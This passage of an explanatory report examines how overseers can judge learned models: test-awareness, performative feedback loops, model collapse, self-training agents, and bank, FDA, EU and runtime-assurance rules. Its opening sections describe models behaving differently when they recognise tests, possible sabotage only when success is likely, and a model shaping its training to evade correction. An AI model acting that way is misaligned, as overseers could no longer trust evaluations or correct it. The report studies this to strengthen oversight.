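The more familiar worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't show which is right, because it would fall under either explanation.

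An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, but found that the models could distinguish tests from real deployment. Some models raised the possibility of a test unprompted more often than others. In its summary of this work, UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

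### Why bias in testing can differ from bias in use

Recognising tests is a form of distribution shift in which the test itself causes the difference. Let h be the chance that a model takes a test for a test, and k the chance that it takes a real case for a test. Let b₀ be its bias when it thinks it is in a test, and b₁ its bias when it thinks the case is real. Then

bias in use − bias in testing = (h − k) × (b₁ − b₀)

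Suppose a bed forecast is accurate when the model classifies a case as a test, and four days too long otherwise. The model correctly classifies 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests. Its bias is therefore 0.4 days in testing and 3.6 days in use. Variance doesn't reveal this difference, because switching between the two behaviours adds 1.44 to the variance in both settings. If a model is instead more biased on cases it classifies as tests, testing exaggerates the bias it will have in use.

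Running more tests of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the model's bias in tests, which may differ from its bias in real use. Making tests more like real use, or testing on real cases, helps by bringing h and k closer together. If the model can't tell tests from real use, its bias is the same in both, whatever its aims are. An overseer should therefore ask developers how well a model can distinguish tests from use, as well as how it scored. The same ability matters during training, where a model's behaviour can shape its later versions.

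Even realistic tests can miss a model that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed, so checks after release also matter. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage a rule covers from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. Each may be before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. If a rule about how a forecast behaves on the ward had been checked only before deployment, the model in the example would have passed with a bias of 0.4 days.

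The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a real example of this gap. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before its own staff used it more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that pre-deployment testing remains necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. A day may have been too short to reproduce long tasks, so this case doesn't show that the model recognised the review.

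Monitoring would soon reveal a bias of 3.6 days in the bed forecast. Outcomes are harder to interpret in other settings because, as Blattner and colleagues note, they arrive late and may not show whether a bad choice or bad luck was to blame. And if a model behaves well until it has one good opportunity to do serious harm, the outcomes will look fine until it takes that opportunity.

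## Systems that change their own training

Outcomes are also a poor check on a system that helps to produce them. Premise 5 excludes such systems by assuming that the data and the right answers do not depend on the system. This assumption can fail when a system's forecasts change the outcomes that its developer later uses to retrain it, or when a model trains on its own output. It can also fail when a system chooses the data or method that produces its next version, or acts to influence how training changes it. These are all cases of self-influenced training, in which the data, the grading or the procedure depends on the system or its earlier versions. Only the case where a system acts to influence its training requires it to have aims of its own, so premise 5 can fail even when premise 4 holds.

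### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose stays on a ward average 10 days when staff see no forecast. When they do see one, they book transport and home care to fit it, so each day in the forecast adds half a day to the stay:

average stay = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

A model fitted to the old records forecasts hospital stays of 10 days, and stays then average 15. Each retraining raises the forecast, first to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 days equals the average stay, so a test would find no bias, even though the forecasts have doubled the time patients spend in hospital.

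Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. This replaces the fixed source of cases in the ordinary decomposition. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the cases it gives rise to returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

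ε < γ / β

ε is the sensitivity, or how far the distribution of cases shifts for each unit of change in the parameters. γ is the loss function's minimum upward curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the bed forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1 for the forecasts to settle. At a sensitivity of 0.5, each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. At 1.2, the forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing.

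The model has changed the outcome it forecasts. An overseer planning beds should compare the forecast with the 20 days that patients now stay. But an overseer deciding whether to allow the model also needs to know about the 10 days they would have stayed without it, and current records no longer contain that figure.

A system can also alter the noise. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose applicants with a certain record default 60% of the time at the standard rate, and their risk rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the bank's forecast is above 50%. The table adapts a coin-flip example from the same paper.

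| Forecast | Actual default rate | Noise | Bias² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0 | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0.0011 | 0.2333 |

The forecast of 62.5% is stable and unbiased. The forecast of 66.7% is too high, yet no other forecast has a lower error, because moving the default rate further from 50% makes defaults easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, but it comes from causing more defaults, which lowers the noise.

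Stable models are close to the lowest-error models when the sensitivity is low, but a stable model may perform poorly when the sensitivity is higher. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining meets the condition for convergence and settles on the model with the highest error.

### Records that follow the patrols

A system can determine which outcomes get recorded without changing the outcomes themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) considers a police officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The chance of visiting each neighbourhood is proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there, and the officer can record a crime only by being there to find it.

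If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and start with one recorded crime each, every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely. One city might end up sending 20% of its patrols to the first neighbourhood, and an identical city 90%. This scatter across possible histories is a form of variance, but each city observes only one history. A city can't tell from its own records whether the split reflects a real difference in crime or early luck, and collecting more of the same records doesn't help.

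If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is no longer random, but worse. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second neighbourhood tends to 100%. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The area with the higher estimate should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulated system eventually sent it all of them.

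Lenders and employers can have the same problem, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Training on a system's own output

Developers train language models on text from the web, and language models now write some of that text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which can happen when each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

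Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on a standard collection of text, had it generate text to replace the whole collection, and fine-tuned the next model on that text. They repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 after training on the real data and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. The increase was minor when they included a random 10% of the original data in each round.

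A simpler case shows where the error comes from. Suppose a hospital fits a normal distribution to 100 real lengths of stay, discards them, draws 100 artificial stays from the fitted distribution, and fits a new distribution to those. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates this process with the same sample size. After one round, the error variance of the estimated mean is a hundredth of the original variance. Each further round adds another hundredth on average, so after 50 rounds the error variance is half the original variance. By then, the fitted variance in a typical run has shrunk to about 60% of its true value, so the model understates how much stays vary. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that expected error grows without limit in this case because the estimated mean drifts, not because rare cases disappear.

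The usual way of measuring variance misses nearly all of this. A developer who refits the 50th version to several new samples from the 49th will find a variance of one hundredth, since every refit starts from the same 49th version. But

variance of version 50 = average variance given version 49 + variance inherited from version 49

or 0.50 = 0.01 + 0.49, in units of the original variance. The decomposition averages over training sets from one fixed source, but here each version is the source of the next one's training set. To find the full variance, the developer would have to replay all 50 rounds many times, starting each time with new real data.

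*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear regression that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-round value if the data accumulate. The table applies the paper's formulas to the estimated mean and assumes a constant spread for the artificial stays.

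| Training data in each round | Error variance after 1 round | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new artificial stays only | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Artificial stays only, 100 more each round | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| All earlier data plus 100 artificial stays | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

When data accumulate, the stays added in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. Over all rounds, these contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6. If the original stays are dropped, making the data set larger slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it.

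Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the last, and it stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. In a model that generates pictures of faces, error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared. Even the "real" stories in the language test came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

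Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this. They find that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and they add a term to the decomposition:

expected error ≈ bias + variance + ζ

where the bias term is already squared and the formula leaves out the noise. With a great deal of data, ζ approaches p²Δ, where p is the synthetic share of the data and Δ is the squared gap between the synthetic answers and the true ones. If 10% of a hospital's records are synthetic and run two days too long, the average forecast will be 0.2 days too long, which adds 0.04 to the squared error however many records the hospital collects. With 1%, the addition is 0.0004. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong collapse because larger training sets eventually stop helping, even if the remaining error is small. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional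 Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same limit for a step-by-step training method like those that developers use for neural networks.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They consider it unrealistic to assume that developers throw away all their old data, and they think developers can readily avoid several of the worst scenarios. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously, and an overseer should too, because average error may hardly change when a model becomes inaccurate for an unusual kind of patient.

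Self-training can also raise bias. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) studies linear models with more weights than training cases and no noise. Such a model can recover only part of the true pattern, and the next model, trained on its outputs, recovers only part of that. With twice as many weights as cases and new inputs each generation, the squared bias reaches half its maximum after one generation and seven-eighths after three.

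### Systems that grade their own answers

A model's own answers can also be used to grade it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had one model generate 32 answers to each maths problem and rewarded those that matched the most common answer, so they needed no answer key. On two of three training sets, accuracy on new problems rose about as much as it did when they trained with the true answers. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward.

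*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model trained this way that answered 0 to a problem about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. The model received full reward for both, although the correct answers appeared in its reasoning.

Training had replaced the variance between runs with bias, so an overseer who tracked only the agreement between runs would have seen an improvement.

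The early success still needs explaining, since many of the majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of the wrong grades depends on whether they have anything in common. Each training step adds up corrections from a batch of problems. If the wrong grades push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful part of the sum grows in proportion to batch size once the batch is large. Quadrupling a large batch then roughly halves the relative effect of the wrong grades. If the wrong grades all push in the same direction, a larger batch doesn't remove their effect.

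Measurements on five models supported this. Majority-vote grades moved the models in almost exactly the same direction as true grades did. Flipping 30% of the true grades at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it.

Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local because it concerns single steps. Over a full run, training on true answers still ended with better performance than self-grading. They expect self-grading to fail where many errors reflect a common misconception, or where training returns to the same problems until the errors build up. This fits a finding by Shafayat and colleagues that performance on one of the two sets that had gone well collapsed after more than two passes through the problems.

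### Systems that train themselves or other models

Some systems also choose the training data and settings. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write training material about it. They updated the model on that material, tested it on questions without showing it the passage, and rewarded it for writing material that led to better answers. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the material worked better than material from the larger GPT-4.1. On visual puzzles, the model also chose settings such as the size and number of its training steps.

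The reward in this method depends on the model that receives the update. Material that helped an earlier version may not help the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues discarded old results and collected new ones from the current version. An overseer's test results can become outdated in the same way.

AI agents can now carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, agents chose the data and the method, and the best agent's models averaged 23.2% on a set of tests, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. In October, *Athanor* (2026) reported that a team of agents had matched or beaten the official version of a small model on average, though on different tests. *RSI Arena* (2026), also from October, gave ten leading models six days each to post-train the same base model, then had them use user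 ratings to train the next version. It cites Anthropic's report that its models already lead about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

Variance over training sets assumes that the fitting procedure stays the same while the data change. When an agent designs the procedure, a fair repeat requires running the agent again, and ten consecutive repeats of a six-day project would take two months. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary automated research, which improves a product, from research that improves the research process itself. The second kind also changes the agent, so repeating an old project with the current agent would not recreate the original conditions.

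Comparing several of the resulting models may not help much. The agents in *Athanor* merged the weights of one another's models and trained models on their own output, so the final candidates can come from the same earlier models and share their errors. An agent may also be able to change the measurement. *PostTrainBench* forbids agents from training on the test questions or altering the grading software, since either could lower the measured error without improving the model.

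### Systems that act to influence their training

All of this can happen without the system having any aims. A system with aims might behave differently on the cases used to train it, to keep training from changing how it behaves on other cases.

The bed forecast ran four days too long except on cases the model classified as tests, so its bias was 0.4 days in testing and 3.6 days in use. Suppose the model recognises training cases equally well, and the developer corrects it by subtracting the average error in those cases, 0.4 days, from every forecast. The bias in use is still 3.2 days, but the average error in the next round of training is zero, which leaves the developer nothing to correct by this method.

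These figures don't prove that the model has an aim, because they would look the same if the training cases came from a ward where stays are easier to predict. A hospital can estimate how much a forecast lengthens stays by varying the forecasts that staff see. But if a system can recognise such an experiment and respond to it, the estimate may apply only to its behaviour during experiments.

### Freezing and re-approving each version

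The most obvious fix is to stop a system from learning while it is in use, and to approve each new version separately. The overseer then has one fixed model to test, whatever the law requires for changes after approval. But the test can still mislead if it uses records from when the previous version was in use. The table uses the earlier example of the ward where forecasts lengthen stays.

| Days added per day forecast | Version | Forecast | Average stay in the test records | Average stay in use | Forecast too short by |
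|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 17.3 |

Every version shows no bias in its test but is wrong in use. The gap in the last column is the useful evidence, because it shrinks if the process is settling down and grows if it isn't. An overseer should therefore check how the previous version performed in use before approving the next one. The overseer should also compare each forecast with the 10-day average from before the first forecast. If the overseer checked only that each forecast was within five days of the previous one, every version in the 0.5 series would pass while the average stay doubled.

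When nobody refits a handwritten rule, its errors don't feed into a later version, even though staff may act on it and so change what happens to patients. This is an advantage of simple rules, but a learned model that stays frozen has it too.

Re-approval becomes less reliable as the number of versions grows. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing and a developer submits 20 faulty versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. AI agents that can produce a new model every few days make this a practical concern, especially if they also choose which versions to submit, as the agents in *RSI Arena* do. Approving the agent doesn't solve the problem, because a frozen agent can keep producing new models.

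### Reference data beyond the system's reach

An overseer can also collect some data that the system did not influence. On the ward, the overseer could hide the forecast from staff for 100 randomly chosen patients. If the standard deviation of their stays were two days, their average stay would have a standard error of 0.2 days, easily small enough to distinguish an average of 10 days from one of 20. The method is harder to justify for a score like NEWS2 or eCARTv5, because a patient could die if an alarm were hidden.

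When the system affects only which cases enter the records, the overseer may be able to correct for that effect. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding records from each neighbourhood in proportion to how often it is patrolled. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two neighbourhoods, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. Neighbourhoods with equal crime rates then contribute equally to the records. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this correction brought the predictions close to the correct ratio on average, though they still fluctuated a good deal.

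Crimes reported by residents also help, because they reach the records wherever officers are. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries would send 46.4% of patrols to the neighbourhood with the 10% crime rate, close to its correct share of 47.6%. With officers' discoveries alone, that neighbourhood would eventually get no patrols. But both repairs assume that the data reflect true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

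For models that train on their own output, the reference can be the original data, as it was in the Shumailov et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. experiments. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats a high enough share of real data as critical. For models that grade themselves, Shafayat et al. found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training.

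An outside judge can also filter a model's output before the model trains on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a judge who only accepts or rejects each example. Filtering reduces variance at first, so the model can improve without new real data. In one experiment, they trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then on 40 rounds of its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images.

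In the long run, however, the model in their analysis converges to the judge's estimates. If the judge overestimates every stay by a day, the model eventually will too, and a stricter judge changes only how fast this happens. The repair replaces an unknown drift with the judge's bias. This is a good exchange if the overseer can measure that bias, but a poor one if the judge is an earlier version of the same model.

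Reference data also become outdated as patients and treatments change. If an agent picks the best of many versions by their scores on a reference set, the winning score will be partly luck. The overseer needs a second set that is not used to choose between versions, and its cases should be hard for the system to tell apart from those in ordinary use.

### Limits on the rate of change

Another repair is to let a system change only a little at a time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes retraining with a penalty that slows changes and prevents large jumps. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining in small steps also reaches a stable model, under a somewhat stricter condition on sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for any updating method whose average loss approaches that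 of the best fixed model in hindsight.

Whether slower change helps depends on the direction of the feedback. For example, a forecast of long traffic delays sends drivers to other roads, which shortens the delays. Suppose the actual delay in minutes is 22 − 1.2 × forecast, so that a forecast of 10 is stable. If the forecast starts at 9 and each new version fully adopts the latest average delay, it moves to 11.2, then 8.6, then 11.7, and the swings keep growing. If each version moves only a tenth of the way to the latest average, the forecast settles at 10 without swinging.

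On the ward, the forecast affects the stays it is later retrained on, and the same limit on retraining only delays the result. If each day forecast adds half a day to the actual stay, full retraining brings a forecast of 10 days to within a day of 20 in four rounds. Moving the forecast only a tenth of the way each round takes 45 rounds. If each day forecast adds 1.2 days, the forecast grows indefinitely even with the smaller steps. The delay is useful if someone notices during it that stays are getting longer.

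The hospital could instead limit the total change by setting each new forecast halfway between the latest average stay and the original 10 days. If each day forecast adds half a day to the stay, the forecast settles at 13.3 days and stays average 16.7 days instead of 20. If each day forecast adds 1.2 days, the forecast settles at 25 days and stays average 40, which is still very long, but without the limit they would keep growing. The limit biases the forecasts, making them too short by 3.3 days in the first case and 15 in the second. An overseer might accept a small known bias to reduce the forecast's influence on patients, but a comparison based only on forecast error would count the bias and leave out the reduced influence.

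The self-grading experiments suggest monitoring how far the model's output has moved from the original model's. Shafayat and colleagues found that this distance rose sharply when accuracy began to fall. Their training already included a weak penalty on the distance, but it did not prevent the collapse. A firm limit on the distance that stopped training until someone checked the model against known answers might have caught it.

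Any limit should also account for how long outcomes take to arrive. If an agent produces a new version every day and the hospital learns the results after a month, about 30 more versions will have followed the first before anyone sees the first version's results. Limiting the change per version would do little, so the overseer should instead limit how much the system can change in total before the outcomes of the last approved version are in.

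## How regulators and engineers limit learned models with rules

Banks, medical device makers and aircraft engineers already work under limits on what a model can do before anyone has seen the results. In most of these schemes, a model makes the ordinary decisions and a simple rule restricts them. Hardly any require an estimate of bias or variance.

### Capital rules for banks

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital, which each country then writes into its own rules. Under these standards, a bank needs capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. With its supervisor's permission, a large bank can use its own models to set many of the weights. Other banks use the standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the weights.

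Two rules limit the models. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, must be at least 3%. The output floor, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, stops models from cutting risk-weighted assets by more than 27.5%:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the models' total and 0.725 × the standardised total

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, with these invented weights:

| Loans | Amount | Model's weight | Standardised weight |
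|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $60 billion | 10% | 35% |
| Company loans | $40 billion | 50% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted total | | $26 billion | $61 billion |

Using its models alone, the bank would need capital of 8% of $26 billion, or $2.1 billion. The output floor raises the risk-weighted total to 72.5% of $61 billion, or $44.2 billion, so the requirement becomes $3.5 billion. If we treat all capital as the same kind, the leverage ratio has no effect here because it requires only $3 billion. It would set the requirement for a bank whose only assets were $100 billion of mortgages, because the floor would then require only $2 billion. These rules limit the models only when the models' estimates of risk are low. If the first bank's models raised the weight on company loans to 120%, its risk-weighted total would be $54 billion, and the models would set the requirement at $4.3 billion.

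Haldane (2013), in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, explained why optimism was a concern. UK supervisors had asked several banks to apply their models to the same loans, and the banks' estimates of the chance of default differed by factors of five to ten. In a Basel Committee exercise on trading portfolios, one bank's model produced a capital requirement of $1 and another's produced one of over $1,000 for the same position. These exercises are noise audits of models, and they come closer than anything else in these schemes to measuring variance across banks.

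The banks' models also drifted in the same direction. At 17 large banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011, while the banks borrowed more and more relative to their capital. Haldane thought the most likely explanation was that banks had gamed the rules. Comparing the banks' models with one another on a single date can't reveal a shift they all share. The shift may be continuing, since BIS (2025) reported that large banks' risk-based capital ratios rose in the second half of 2024 while their leverage ratios stayed stable. This implies that average risk weights fell again, though the loans may have become safer.

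A floor reduces variance but adds bias. Suppose five banks' models put the risk-weighted total for the same portfolio at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 (in billions of dollars), and the right figure is 40. The models are unbiased on average, with a variance of 200. The floor lifts the three lowest figures to 44.2, which cuts the variance to 38 and adds a squared bias of 73, so expected squared error falls from 200 to 111. If the right figure is 30, the floor instead raises the error from 300 to 381. A supervisor who relied on the decomposition would set a higher floor where models disagree more or tend to be too low, but the agreed floor is 72.5% however accurate a bank's models are.

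The output floor has been introduced slowly. Euromoney's *Bankers welcome final Basel III rules through gritted teeth* described a nine-year phase-in, and Grant Thornton finds that countries have since adapted the Basel standards in materially different ways. The floor's average effect looks modest. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* gives that figure for the whole package of reforms at 84 large banks, using data from the end of 2024, and the floor is one source of the increase.

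### Scrutiny by importance and complexity

Capital rules limit the effect a model's output can have. Banks also need to decide how closely to check each model, and from 2011 the main American guidance on this was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

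The new guidance bases the level of scrutiny on a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it depends on and problems in its data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the output and what the output is for. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for any change that would make it material. A material model needs more rigorous testing, review by independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed, and regular comparison of its output with real outcomes.

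Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to choose which customers get a marketing email, and a four-input regression to estimate losses on $50 billion of mortgages. The bank should check the regression more closely, even though the network is more complex and may well have the larger error, because an error of one percentage point in the regression's loss rate is worth $500 million. An overseer who included harm in the loss function would rank the models the same way, but with more work.

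Complexity is a weaker guide because a model's size is a poor predictor of its variance, though it better indicates how hard the model is to check. The agencies accept that reviewing a model's theory may be impractical, and they suggest measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others instead. They also want banks to consider risk across models that share data or assumptions, which testing one model's bias and variance would not cover.

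The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. Banks must work out their own controls for these systems, and KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them. A loan officer's checklist and an AI agent that approves loans may therefore both escape this kind of review.

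The guidance is also less strict than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. Banks can now decide how often to review their models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

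### Changes approved in advance

Banks' annual reviews were not designed for retraining, which could require a new approval for every new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current, non-binding guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

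In a plan, the manufacturer describes each intended change, gives a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass marks for the tests in advance, and the test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. A manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol exactly and keeps a record (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The ordinary rules apply to any other change.

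One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. Suppose the original catches 90% of cases and the margin is two percentage points. If each version only had to stay within two points of the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity to 80%. Because each version is compared with the original, one that catches less than 88% should fail, however many updates came before it.

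The decision can depend very little on measured error. In another example, a manufacturer takes software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and retrains the model on the same images to find air around a collapsed lung. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but it still needs a new application because the plan did not include it. Missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube, and FDA has not reviewed how doctors would use the new result.

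The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers define limits on how far automatic updates can change the device. It also asks whether they plan to restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Restoring an earlier version would help with a bad update, but not with test data that the device itself has altered. When an alarm prompts a nurse to treat a patient in time, the patient may never become unstable, and the alarm can then look false in the record. A model retrained to avoid these apparent errors could stop sounding the alarm for the kind of patients it had helped. Testing on records from wards without the software would reduce this risk.

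Other countries may follow a similar approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt these plans. For generative AI, FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, which it opened for comment in August (FDA, 2026). According to Covington (2026), the paper's framework ranks a function by what it does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

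### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets duties according to how a system is used. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. According to Cooley, that regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the risk-based approach as unchanged.

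Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

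The Act also requires the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence and training. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to compare overrides with outcomes, so a lender could meet the requirement with reviewers who made decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. The effect of this rule depends largely on how regulators interpret "biased". The bed forecast that doubled patients' stays ended up with no statistical bias, so an overseer who checked only for statistical bias would have found nothing to correct. It is also unclear how far the rule applies to a model that doesn't learn while in use but is retrained by its developer every few months on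 the outcomes.

A new version may instead count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer specified in advance and documented don't count. This arrangement resembles the FDA's plans and has the same weakness, which is that the developer may plan for the wrong changes.

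### A fallback that takes over

These legal checks take weeks or years, which is too slow for a machine that can crash in seconds. Engineers instead use runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system as it runs and switches control to a simpler system before the first can do harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws based on those of the 747.

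The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the machine is in danger, while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate the states from which recovery is certain and let the complex controller run only in those states.

Suppose a learned controller drives a delivery cart along a hospital corridor, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. Let v be the cart's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the most the learned controller could accelerate during that delay, and b the braking rate. For a stationary obstacle, the monitor must switch when the distance falls to

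d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the cart covers during the delay, and the last is its braking distance. At 2 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and with a and b both at 1 metre per second squared, d is 4.25 metres. If the monitor triggered only when the cart was 2.5 metres from the obstacle, the cart would hit it at 1 metre a second even if the learned controller had not accelerated the cart during the delay.

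The switching distance must also allow for people moving. In the worst case, the cart takes 3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1 metre a second covers 3 metres in that time, so the switching distance becomes 7.25 metres. Suppose that on a typical trip something comes within 4.25 metres of the cart 5 times and within 7.25 metres 30 times, and that each stop takes 12 seconds. The longer distance then lengthens the trip by six minutes instead of one. If most of those stops seem pointless, staff may be tempted to turn the monitor off. The engineers also need a rule for handing control back, usually with a wider margin, so that the cart doesn't switch back and forth at the boundary.

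The calculation uses the learned controller's greatest possible acceleration, not its accuracy. A controller with more bias or variance would trigger the fallback more often and make deliveries more slowly, but it would not cause more collisions as long as the other assumptions held. This makes runtime assurance attractive for models whose errors are too rare to measure, or that might behave differently in tests than in use.

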